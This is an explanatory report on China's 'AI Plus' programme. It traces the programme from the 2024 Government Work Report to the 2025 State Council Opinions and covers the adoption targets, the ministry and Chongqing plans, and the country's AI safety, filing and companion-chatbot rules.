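# China's "AI Plus" initiative, from the 2024 Government Work Report to the 2025 State Council Opinions

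## What is "AI Plus", and how did one clause in 2024 become a national programme?

"AI Plus" (人工智能+) is the Chinese government's programme for spreading artificial intelligence through the economy, public services and public administration. It focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. The government wants factories, hospitals, schools and its own offices to adopt AI, and Chinese companies to sell the devices and software for it. Premier Li Qiang announced the programme in March 2024, in a single clause of a long speech. By August 2025 it had a full policy document with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

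Li heads the State Council, China's cabinet. Every March the premier delivers the Government Work Report to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, reviewing the past year and setting tasks for the coming one. Ministries, provinces and cities then base their own plans on the report, so even a few words in it can matter a good deal.

The August 2025 document is what Chinese officials call Opinions (意见), which are closer to instructions from the central government to the rest of the government than to advice. The State Council (2025) addressed these Opinions to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and province-level municipalities, and to its own ministries and commissions, but not to companies or citizens. They create no offences or penalties, so a company does not break the law by ignoring AI Plus. Offences and penalties need a statute or a regulation, and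 the newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, noted that the Opinions call for progress on AI legislation.

Opinions can direct officials and steer money. Geopolitechs also highlighted the passages on financial and fiscal support and on the role of state capital. Within days of publication, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning ministry, issued a roadmap of funding and reforms, as Zhu reported for the business outlet Yicai in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action*. The ministry also wanted to prevent "disorderly competition", which suggests that it expected local governments and companies to respond, perhaps too eagerly.

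### The clause of March 2024

On 5 March 2024 Li promised more research and application of big data and AI, then said the government would "launch an AI Plus initiative" and build digital industry clusters able to compete internationally. The clause is eight characters and a plus sign in the Chinese text, which appears in *Bilingual* (Li, 2024), a Chinese-English edition of the report. It comes in the paragraph on the digital economy, among promises about the industrial internet, smart cities, digital villages and a national computing system. Li named no sectors and set no targets for the initiative, and did not mention safety in that paragraph. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a one-sentence notice that morning, *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024).

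The paragraph falls under the first task of the year, which was to modernise industry and develop "new quality productive forces" faster. Mo (2024), in *Chinese premier calls for promotion of AI*, traced this phrase of Xi Jinping's to his tour of Heilongjiang province in September 2023, and explained it as productivity that breaks with the traditional way of growing and rests on advanced technology, efficiency and quality. In simpler terms, it means growth from better technology rather than from more labour and capital, so AI Plus entered policy as a tool for growth.

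Xu and Castro (2024), in *What's Next After the Two Sessions for AI in China*, wrote that the content of the initiative was still an open question, and discussed proposals that delegates and advisers had made during the annual meetings. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security company 360, wanted large technology companies to partner with research institutions, as Microsoft had with OpenAI. He also wanted national open-source models. Lei Jun of the phone maker Xiaomi suggested AI classes in schools. Zhang Yi, a lawyer, asked for an AI law that would sort algorithms by risk. Open-source development later became a prominent part of the 2025 Opinions, though this alone does not show that Zhou's proposal influenced them.

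For three decades, premiers had closed the session with a long press conference for Chinese and foreign media, where a reporter might have asked Li what he meant. *China's Parliamentary Sessions 2024* (Chen, 2024) records that the session's organisers scrapped the press conference for 2024 and the rest of Li's term.

Li came closest to an explanation on 13 March, two days after the meetings ended, when he toured AI sites in Beijing. Xinhua's *Chinese premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2024) is the official account. At the operations centre of a self-driving zone, Li asked for more help with standards, so that better self-driving technology would benefit the car industry and smart cities. At the offices of Baidu, the search and AI company, he said that China should make use of its many places to apply AI, and he called for "a more relaxed environment" for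 the industry. He urged Naura, which makes chip-production equipment, to invest more in research. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, he asked for breakthroughs in core technologies, aiming for the advanced international level, according to Mo.

Li then chaired a symposium, where he described AI as an important engine of new quality productive forces and asked for progress on computing power, data and algorithms. He said supervision should be "inclusive and prudential" and keep to a bottom line of safety. Li thus mentioned safety publicly within eight days of the work report, as a minimum condition on fairly light regulation. Neither Xinhua nor Mo quoted him using the words "AI Plus" that day, but the connection to the new initiative is a reasonable inference from the timing and the subject.

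### From the first report to the second

Li had named the initiative but said almost nothing about what it involved, and local governments began to fill in the details. By March 2025 they were working on a variety of initiatives, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. In Beijing, for example, Beijing Daily's *Beijing's First 'Gigafactory' of Large Models Unveiled in Shijingshan* (2024) described a district cluster for large AI models that had drawn more than 60 companies since the start of the year, with a new Baidu base to serve them. The district put its AI revenue for the first three quarters at 79.27 billion yuan. It is hard to know how much of this Li's clause had caused. The link is clearer in the city's 2025 work report, which adopted the name. The Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's guide to the city's policy terms, *读懂北京:“人工智能+”行动计划* (2025), explains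 an "AI Plus action plan" for opening up healthcare, education, advanced manufacturing and other fields to AI.

The central government was also applying the label to particular fields. On 10 February 2025 Li chaired a State Council meeting on weak consumer spending. Xinhua's notice of the meeting, *李强主持召开国务院常务会议*, lists "AI Plus consumption" among the new kinds of consumption that officials there wanted to promote.

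Three weeks later, Li returned to AI Plus in his second work report and this time gave its purpose, which was to "combine digital technologies with China's manufacturing and market strengths". In its official English text, *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2025) also promised support for the wide application of large AI models and for connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, intelligent robots and smart manufacturing equipment. Most of these products are smart terminals, the official term for devices with AI built in. The passage still gave no numbers or deadline and did not mention safety.

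The order of tasks in the Government Work Report had also changed. In 2024 new quality productive forces came first and domestic demand third, but in 2025 consumption and investment came first. Consumers buy cars and phones, so the product list responded to the government's worry about demand as well as supporting its industrial plans.

Chen Changsheng, deputy head of the group that drafted the report, gave the official explanation, which China Policy summarised. The aim was to exploit breakthroughs in AI by combining them with China's digital capabilities, manufacturing and market size. Chen wanted AI in industry, farming and services, and models built for specialised uses. He also argued for large-scale deployment in fields such as education, healthcare and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). His warning against too many "private deployments", in which each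 organisation sets up its own system, was more specific than anything in the report. He said these would lead to fragmentation. He preferred mass adoption followed by quick revision, so that use would improve the technology.

Chen spoke soon after DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, had won worldwide attention for its models. China Policy listed that success as part of the background, along with the dancing robots that Unitree had shown on the televised Spring Festival gala. Chen noted that global markets were reassessing Chinese assets, partly because of AI. Li had announced AI Plus a year earlier, so DeepSeek's success cannot explain the initiative's origin, but it may well explain the second version's confident tone and new emphasis on large models. However, China Policy did not report Chen crediting DeepSeek with any particular line.

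Some provinces acted before there was a national plan. On 19 April 2025 a Guangdong government office published 30 types of AI Plus application, ten in manufacturing and the rest in education, healthcare and safety. In its notice, *关于发布“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）的通知* (2025), the office cited provincial policy as its authority and told the departments in charge of each industry to open up places where companies could try the technology.

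### Approval and publication

The State Council approved the Opinions on 31 July 2025, at a meeting that Li chaired. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the fullest English version of the official account in *China Approves "AI +" Action Plan to Drive Industrial Integration* (2025). The State Council called for large-scale commercial use of AI, on the grounds that China's complete industrial system, vast market and many possible applications would let innovation and use reinforce each other. Government departments and state-owned enterprises were to set the example, partly by opening their own operations to new AI products. The State Council also called for better security and for AI governance that could adapt quickly and involve many parties, which added to the programme the attention to safety missing from the AI Plus passages of both work reports.

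The meeting that took up AI Plus also arranged interest subsidies on consumer loans and on loans to service businesses, to counter weak demand. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading policy body, had met the day before to settle economic work for the rest of the year. Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *Steps to spur consumption, enhance vitality*, reported that the official index of manufacturing activity had fallen to 49.3 in July, its fourth straight month below the 50 mark that separates growth from contraction. New orders had also dropped. The slowdown helps to explain why the government presented the Opinions as economic news, though this does not show that it prompted them, since they followed from a commitment Li had made in March. Xu Zhaoyuan, a researcher at the State Council's own think tank, told Fan (2025), in *AI drive key to high-end growth*, that the document answered the market's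 concerns.

The Opinions are dated 21 August 2025 but became public on 26 August, when *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (Fan, 2025) reported them. Some English summaries give the earlier date as the day of release. The Opinions cover six fields, from science to global cooperation, and set adoption targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for smart terminals and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

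On the same day, NDRC officials said that the Opinions responded to problems companies had raised, including fragmented applications and inactive open-source communities, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported that the ministry also cited disagreement about what AI was good for, difficulty matching suppliers with customers, and projects that failed at the "last mile" before practical use. The NDRC coordinates AI Plus and had good reason to present the document as timely, but its list of problems still amounts to an admission that a year and a half of local initiatives had left many companies unsure what to do with AI.

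### Li's idea or the Party's?

The wider aim of AI Plus is older than Li's premiership, although Li announced the policy, repeated it and chaired the meeting that approved the Opinions. The State Council had published a national AI plan in July 2017, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), and stated in its opening lines that it was acting on the instructions of the Party's Central Committee. Xi has described AI as a strategic technology that pulls other industries along like the lead goose of a flock, a remark that the state broadcaster's research institute, 中央广播电视总台研究院, placed at the front of a report on the subject. Li opened his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2024 by citing a letter that Xi had written to the first conference in 2018, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024).

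The Party also saw the work report before the legislature did. On 29 February 2024 Xi chaired a Politburo meeting that discussed the draft and called for faster development of new quality productive forces, according to Xinhua reports reprinted in *学习材料* (2024), a set of study materials from the Beijing Institute of Technology's Party committee. On the day Li delivered the report, Xi endorsed it in front of delegates from Jiangsu province. He told them to develop the new productive forces according to local conditions, and warned against rushing in, creating a bubble and applying a single model everywhere. A year later, the heading above the AI Plus passage in Li's report included "in light of local conditions", a phrase that can be traced to Xi's remarks.

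There is no sign of the same route for AI Plus itself. Xinhua's summary of the Politburo meeting does not mention AI, and its reports of Xi's meetings with delegates on 5, 6 and 7 March 2024 do not use the words "AI Plus". The closest he came was on 7 March, when he asked military delegates for better coordination of major projects in "intelligent technology" and more use of their results. The name suggests that the State Council was the source, since it follows the pattern of "Internet Plus", which the work report introduced in 2015 under Premier Li Keqiang, and "Smart Plus", which appeared in the 2019 report.

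Chen Gang, who wrote the study of the 2024 session, would probably give Li less credit. In his reading, the government now closely follows the Party line, and that year's revision of the law on the State Council ended any separation of power between Party and state. This fits the public record on the policy's direction, but neither Xinhua's reports nor China Policy's summary of Chen Changsheng's explanation shows who put the clause into the draft or whether Li asked for it.

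The Party's later backing is much better documented. In December 2025 the Central Economic Work Conference, where the leadership sets economic policy for the coming year, called for deepening and expanding AI Plus. China Electronics News (2026) found the same wording in the March 2026 work report and 15th Five-Year Plan. On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued Opinions on new quality productive forces that ordered full implementation of AI Plus (Zhang, 2026, *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署*). A week later Li chaired a State Council meeting to hear how the work was going.

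## What do the 2025 Opinions ask for, and how far have they been carried out?

The State Council's Opinions, translated into English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), are mostly a long list of tasks for officials, sorted into six areas. The table gives a few tasks from each area.

| Area | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Build large models for scientific research and shared scientific datasets; combine AI with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G |
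| Industry | Use AI at every stage of manufacturing, from design to after-sales service; develop farm robots and AI-assisted breeding |
| Consumption | Develop connected cars, AI phones, home devices and wearables; open up services such as AI assistants and companions |
| Livelihoods | Introduce AI study partners and virtual teachers; help doctors with diagnosis |
| Governance | Use AI in government paperwork and public tendering; improve disaster warnings and pollution monitoring |
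| Global cooperation | Share open-source technology; help developing countries to obtain computing power, data and talent |

Few of these tasks are precise. The State Council often tells officials to "explore" or "promote" something, and it sets no deadline or budget for any single task. Some tasks also conflict. Under the livelihoods heading, the State Council wants AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, but it also wants officials to assess the risk to employment and steer resources towards fields that create jobs. It doesn't say what officials should do when a useful system would put people out of work.

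### What the government promised to supply

The rest of the document mostly concerns what companies and public bodies need before they can use AI. The State Council wants more basic research on models, more efficient training and a system for assessing what models can do. It also wants better datasets and copyright rules suited to AI, and it encourages experiments in paying data suppliers according to the value their data adds. It supports work on AI chips and very large computing clusters, as well as the national network that moves computing to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper.

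The Opinions also provide for national pilot bases (中试基地), named after the stage between the laboratory and full production. At these bases, companies can try AI on the problems of one industry before they pay to install it. In Jinan, for example, Inspur Yunzhou is building a base for industrial software, where it plans 20 demonstration "scenarios", according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). In Chinese policy, a scenario (场景) is a particular job in a particular setting, such as checking parts for defects on a production line. The State Council also asked for rules that tolerate failed trials. Such rules matter most to managers of state-owned firms, who might otherwise avoid anything that could waste public money.

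The provisions on open source are more concrete than most. The State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects and to recognise such contributions when evaluating staff. It wants AI education at every level of schooling, and it supports companies that use shares and stock options to attract talent. Wei and Zou reported for Xinhua that by November 2026 the NDRC was planning to add model trainers and data labellers to the national list of occupations.

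The State Council promised more fiscal support and more "patient capital", meaning long-term investment that does not need a quick return. It also called for risk-sharing arrangements, government purchasing that favours AI, and better ways to judge how state investors in AI perform. But the Opinions contain no budget, so the money has to come through ministries, local governments, state funds and banks.

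### The adoption targets

The only numerical targets in the Opinions are for adoption of applications such as new-generation smart terminals and AI agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AI should also reach "broad and deep integration" with all six areas by 2027, but this goal has no figure attached, so officials have to judge whether it has been met. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

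The Chinese text uses the same term, 普及率, for the 2027 and 2030 targets, although the English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The term refers to how widespread something is, but the State Council did not define the rate, give a starting figure or say which population it covers. The words "such as" also leave open which products count. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, also found no guidance on how to measure progress.

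The adoption rate depends heavily on what officials count. Suppose a county has 100,000 adults and 4,000 firms. Of the adults, 72,000 own a phone with built-in AI and 31,000 use an AI agent at least once a week. Of the firms, 600 use agents in their work. The adoption rate is 72% if officials count phone owners, 31% if they count weekly users and 15% if they count firms. The first figure meets the 2027 target, but the other two are less than half of it. If 300 of the 400 largest firms use agents, counting only those 400 firms gives a rate of 75%.

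Device ownership is the easiest of these measures to satisfy, since people replace their phones anyway. Companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, AI computers and other smart terminals in 2025, according to NDRC figures cited in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). The NDRC expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. If it counts devices, much of the increase will come from people replacing old ones, whether or not they use the AI features.

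### From the State Council to the ministries

Under the NDRC's coordination, ministries and provinces write their own plans to suit their circumstances. Many more numbers appeared at this stage.

Energy was one of the first sectors to get a plan. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), issued by the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration, sets a 2027 target of having five or more specialised models in deep use in fields such as power grids, coal, and oil and gas. Officials are also to identify at least ten demonstration projects, explore 100 scenarios and write or improve 100 technical standards. The uses include predicting when equipment will fail, balancing the supply of renewable power with demand, and taking over dangerous work in coal mines and on offshore rigs.

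Eight government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued the manufacturing plan, which MIIT posted on 7 January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets a target of three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing by 2027. By then the ministries also want 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical scenarios and 1,000 "benchmark" firms for others to copy. They encourage local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models, which are one of the few specific forms of the promised financial support that a company can apply for.

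In September 2026 MIIT added a plan for the software industry. The ministry wants more than 20,000 major software firms to have AI coding tools and development platforms by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (Yan, 2026). It also wants 100 benchmark applications of agent-based software and at least five good open-source projects.

The main targets in these plans are mostly counts of things officials can list. A list of 1,000 benchmark firms doesn't show what share of China's manufacturers use AI, or how much they use it. The software target comes closest to measuring adoption, but calculating a rate would still require knowing the total number of major software firms and deciding what counts as using a tool.

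### Chongqing sets a higher target

Local governments could also compete. Chongqing, a province-level municipality in the south-west with more than 30 million people, issued its action plan on 13 December 2025, less than four months after the Opinions became public. The plan aims for an adoption rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and above 80% by 2027. The city named the bureaus responsible for each task and put its executive vice-mayor in charge of coordination. AI spending that qualifies as research funding now counts as profit when the city assesses the performance of state-owned firms, so managers have less reason to fear that investment will make their results look worse.

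On 31 July 2026 Chongqing issued a five-year plan for AI with a table of 13 indicators. The table gives a 2030 target of 90% for the adoption rate, but has only a dash in the column for 2025. The plan does not explain how to calculate the rate, and it classes the target as an expectation, which is weaker than a binding target. Chongqing had set a 70% target for 2026 more than seven months earlier, yet it had published no starting figure and was still promising to build a system for monitoring key AI indicators in line with national arrangements. The city left out parts of the 2025 action plan when it published it, so a method may exist in the missing text, but then it would be odd that the later table has no figure for 2025.

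Even the baselines that Chongqing did publish seem to depend heavily on definitions. In a draft of the five-year plan, the city's development and reform commission counted 89 AI companies, 340 high-quality datasets and 100 AI Plus scenarios in 2025. The final version gives 392 companies, 85 datasets and 30 scenarios for the same year, with no explanation. The company count rose while the other two fell, so officials probably changed what they were counting. An adoption rate for phones, robots and software agents would be much harder to measure than the number of companies.

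### Adoption by late 2026

The March 2026 work report renewed the commitment to AI Plus, as did the 15th Five-Year Plan, and called for faster use of smart terminals and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). It was also the first work report to include the goal of creating "new forms of smart economy", according to Ma's *Smart economy gateway to immense potential* (2026).

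Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), the official account of the State Council's progress review on 16 October, has no adoption figures. Official summaries of such meetings are short, so the ministries may still have had them. The account also reports a call for a better match between the supply of AI and the demand for it. The NDRC had named this problem in August 2025, so the government evidently did not consider it solved.

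The NDRC disclosed more on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its innovation and high-tech department, announced that China had built more than 10,000 advanced-level smart factories, which use AI widely for quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported the figure. "Advanced" is only the second-lowest of the four levels in the government's smart-factory scheme. The highest level had 49 factories after officials added 34 in November, according to Yicai Global's *China Expands List of Flagship Smart Factories in Industrial AI Drive* (2026).

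Those 34 factories reported an average rise of 34.4% in labour productivity, according to a state television report relayed by Global Times' *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation* (2026). At an asphalt factory in Shandong, an AI system that adjusts production settings cut manual operations in the control room by more than 80%, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). These gains are large if the figures are right, but officials chose the factories as models for others, and the reports do not compare them with similar factories without AI. The figures therefore give some idea of what AI can do in a well-run plant, but they are little guide to its effect in an average one.

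State-owned firms have also moved quickly. The agency that supervises the largest of them has published around 100 benchmark scenarios in 20 sectors, and the firms have built more than 100 industry-specific models, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. At the steelmaker Baowu, an AI system that manages a furnace from loading to tapping brings in tens of millions of yuan a year. The NDRC reported in July that it had set up more than 30 pilot bases and that state-owned firms had opened more than 1,000 scenarios to AI suppliers.

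In July the NDRC put the overall "penetration" of AI in key industries above 80%, and Xinhua repeated the figure on 1 December. This doesn't show that China beat its 70% target a year early, because the target concerns smart terminals, agents and similar applications. Zhu and Zhang also used a different Chinese term, 渗透率, for the 80% figure. Neither report explains which industries count as key or how much AI a firm must use to be included. An overall figure also doesn't show the wide differences between sectors, which Sun Xin, an engineer at a government research academy, had already raised in China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025).

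Another figure from the July briefing points to a much lower level of use. The NDRC counted more than 20 million visits a month to office agents built around AI. Even if every visit came from a different person, that would be less than 2% of China's population. People also use agents in other products, so this figure doesn't measure the overall adoption rate, but it shows how widely estimates could differ.

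Nearly all the figures so far come from ministries, state media or the firms themselves, so independent ones would help. A regular survey of people and companies would be a better guide than a count of factories. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) has surveyed internet use since 1997, and its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) covers generative AI and small and medium-sized businesses. But CNNIC is also an official body, and the share of people who use generative AI is different from the share who own a smart terminal or use an agent.

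### Do the targets help?

The case for the targets rests on speed. In August 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a research centre under the NDRC, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). The United States Studies Centre argued that the tight timetable would push institutions to start AI projects at once, even without a way to measure the result. Local freedom may also help, since a port and a hospital have different needs, and the State Council told officials to spread whatever worked best. Chongqing's early plan and higher target fit this account, but they are evidence only of fast planning, not of greater AI use in the city.

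The opposing case is that officials will produce whatever their superiors count. Chongqing's five-year plan promised 50 AI Plus "future factories", 50 "future schools", 30 "future hospitals" and 15 "future nursing homes". It also promised five "future farms", down from 50 in the draft. A city can meet such targets by giving the title to suitable places, and the numbers may have little to do with what farmers or patients need.

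Duplication is a related risk. Chongqing's plan supports clusters for embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) in 14 named districts and development zones, and smart-car clusters in 12. The plan does not divide the work among these places, though each might specialise in a different part of the industry. If one city spreads its support this widely, the risk across dozens of provinces and cities is considerable. The NDRC had worried about "disorderly competition" from the start.

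Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that the pace should vary by industry. He said mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could go first because they have clear problems and measurable benefits. He wanted slower progress in education, healthcare and public administration, and warned against following trends and putting concepts ahead of results. A single national adoption rate does not reflect this difference, but the NDRC's priorities for 2026 to 2030 do so better. Wang wanted to start with mining, work at height and emergency rescue, and promised guidance on classifying scenarios, Han Zhongnan reported for Securities Times.

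An adoption target may not address the main difficulty in manufacturing. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's own think tank, told China Daily that strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost hinder the wide use of AI in factories more than the limits of large models do. An office worker can correct a chatbot's occasional mistake, but a wrong setting in a chemical plant could ruin a batch or hurt someone. A system that works in one factory may also need new data and months of adjustment in the next, which a small manufacturer may be unable to afford. Pilot bases, shared datasets and vouchers address these problems more directly than a national adoption target does. Yang also expected AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure, so building data centres could raise the growth figures before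 most factories gain much from AI.

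## What do the Opinions say about safety and governance?

The State Council addresses faulty or harmful AI mainly in the last two of the Opinions' 14 numbered items. Item 13 covers laws and regulation, as well as funding promises. Item 14 covers 安全 (anquan), which can mean either safety (protection from accidents) or security (protection from deliberate harm). It would be a failure of anquan if a factory robot accidentally injured a worker or if a hacker took control of the robot.

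The general requirements at the start of the Opinions include the phrase 安全可控. Its first two characters can mean either "safety" or "security", so English translators have to choose. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the phrase as "security and controllability", while Geopolitechs uses "safe controllability". Chinese technology policy has often used the same phrase for equipment that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, so it is weak evidence that the drafters were thinking about AI escaping human control.

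### Items 13 and 14

In item 14, the State Council asks for better protection of models, data, infrastructure and applications. It names three sources of risk: black-box models, where nobody can trace how the model reached an answer; hallucination, where a model states false things with confidence; and algorithms that are biased against some groups of people. All three would worry a hospital or bank considering an AI system, so work on them would help adoption as well as safety.

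The State Council also wants a system to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. It did not name an agency to run the system or explain what would count as an emergency. The wording came from Xi, who had called for the same system at a Politburo study session in April 2025, four months earlier.

The Opinions call for regulation to be "inclusive and prudent", much as Li had put it in March 2024, with "categorized and graded management". This means sorting AI by type and level of risk, and setting stricter rules for higher risks. The State Council left others to define the categories and grades. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, described a possible scheme to Zhang in October 2026. He would require testing and filing before launch in medicine, finance, energy and government, and have a person make the final decision in high-risk uses. For office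 software and entertainment, he would mostly rely on companies to test themselves. Officials have not adopted his proposals as a national scheme.

Item 13 calls for legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. In Chinese policy this phrase covers both growth and control, so it does not indicate how strict a law would be. The item also calls for improving the existing system of security assessment and filing (备案), which means registering an algorithm or AI service with the regulator.

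### How assessment and filing work

The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content. It built the system through three sets of rules. The first, in March 2022, covered algorithms that recommend or rank content. The second, in January 2023, covered "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. In August 2023 the CAC and other departments extended the system to generative AI services for the public.

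Most of the burden falls on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that could sway or organise large numbers of people. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), providers of such recommendation services must file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. Under the deep synthesis rules, companies that supply the underlying technology must file as well. In a filing, the company tells the CAC what kind of algorithm it uses and what it is for, and gives its own assessment of the risks.

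For generative AI, the tests are mostly about content. Under a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, a company tests its model with at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The risks to check for include political content, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. A model that meets this threshold passes this part of the assessment, however capable it is.

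This emphasis comes from the system's origins. The first article of the CAC's 2022 deep synthesis rules (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*) lists promoting "core socialist values" as a purpose, ahead of national security and citizens' rights. The privacy association IAPP found in *China's new AI rules* that China's earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on autonomous AI agents. Yet the State Council was pushing hard for wider use of agents, which are among the products in its adoption targets.

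### Policing and jobs

Under the governance heading, the State Council discusses a different kind of anquan, the use of AI to protect the public and the state. It wants AI used in workplace safety inspections, disaster prevention, early warning for the police, and "maintaining and shaping national security". It also wants AI to help govern the internet through "precise identification of information", which would probably include finding posts that censors want to remove.

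None of this makes AI itself safer, and some of it could add risks. If a police system matches a face to the wrong name, officers may question or detain an innocent person. The warnings about bias and opaque models in item 14 would apply to such a system, but the State Council did not connect the two passages. It also did not set out a way for people to challenge decisions made with the help of a police or government system.

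The Opinions also cover employment, but the two English translations disagree about what is to be assessed. In the Georgetown translation, the State Council wants to strengthen "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", so AI would do the assessing. Geopolitechs has "employment-risk assessment of AI applications", so officials would assess what AI does to jobs. The second version fits the context better, because the sentence goes on to discuss reducing the effect on employment. The State Council did not say who should carry out the assessment, and the clause places no new duty on a company that plans to replace its call centre with AI agents.

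### Companionship and the chatbot rules

The Opinions promote AI companionship in two sections. In the section on consumption, the State Council wants companies to develop companion apps faster and to expand "cognitive and emotional consumption". In the section on livelihoods, it wants AI to offer comfort and company, and to help care for children and older people. The Opinions don't mention that users might become dependent on such products.

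Regulators took up this problem within eight months, when the CAC and four other bodies issued measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. The NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus, was one of the five, so it jointly issued limits on a product that the Opinions promote. The first article of the measures also uses the phrase "healthy development", according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

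The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- Providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage dependence or manipulate them into harmful decisions.
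- They may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.
- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily.
- If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

A provider has to assess its service before launch and send the report to the provincial branch of the CAC. It must do so again after major technical changes and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores have to check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, when a violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford this, so the power to suspend a service or remove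 it from app stores probably matters more.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, connect the measures to the Opinions' promotion of companion apps and find several weaknesses in the measures. The measures identify vulnerable users by a single standard, and Dong and Wang want regulators to consider mental state as well. For example, a lonely or depressed 35-year-old gets less protection than a contented teenager, although the rules on dependence and emergencies cover both. Dong and Wang also want duties divided more clearly between the company that runs a service and those that supply it indirectly.

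The chatbot measures were part of a wider set of rules. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list ethics review measures from ten departments, standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans, all from around the same few weeks. The ethics measures require organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up review committees, and some high-risk projects also need expert review.

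### What the State Council left out

The Opinions set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the point at which a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and they require no special tests for the most advanced models. Item 7 calls for a system to evaluate models, but its stated purpose is to improve their performance. The Opinions don't discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. They give no date for a law and set no penalties, which a document of this type could not create anyway.

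Chinese officials were aware of the more severe risks. On 15 September 2025, less than three weeks after the Opinions became public, Chinese cybersecurity bodies guided by the CAC released a revised AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the danger of AI escaping human control. But the Framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

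Safety appears to come second to adoption in the Opinions. The State Council set numerical targets for adoption but none for safety, and it placed the safety item, item 14, just before the closing instructions. A mayor who expects questions about the adoption rate has little reason to delay a project for extra testing. The State Council's meeting of 29 June 2026 had a similar balance. Xinhua reported a call for faster large-scale commercial use of AI, with a reminder to uphold "the bottom line of AI security".

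The Opinions are a plan for adoption, addressed to officials, and China puts its binding safety rules in other documents. The chatbot measures, for example, show that regulators can restrict a product while the rest of the government promotes it. This division is a good explanation for the lack of penalties and detailed tests in the Opinions. It is a weaker one for how they treat the most severe risks, because the main binding rules don't address those risks either. Filing is mostly about content, and the user thresholds for chatbots depend on how many people use them rather than on what the model can do. A powerful coding model with no companion features would not trigger those thresholds.

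### Progress towards a law

The first change to a statute came on 28 October 2025, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law. A new article, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also encourages the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. The article gives AI a firmer legal basis but places no specific new duty on developers.

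A separate AI law has moved slowly. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review, none of them on AI. "Healthy development of AI" appears only among the preparatory projects, which departments should study and draft and the committee will review "as circumstances allow".

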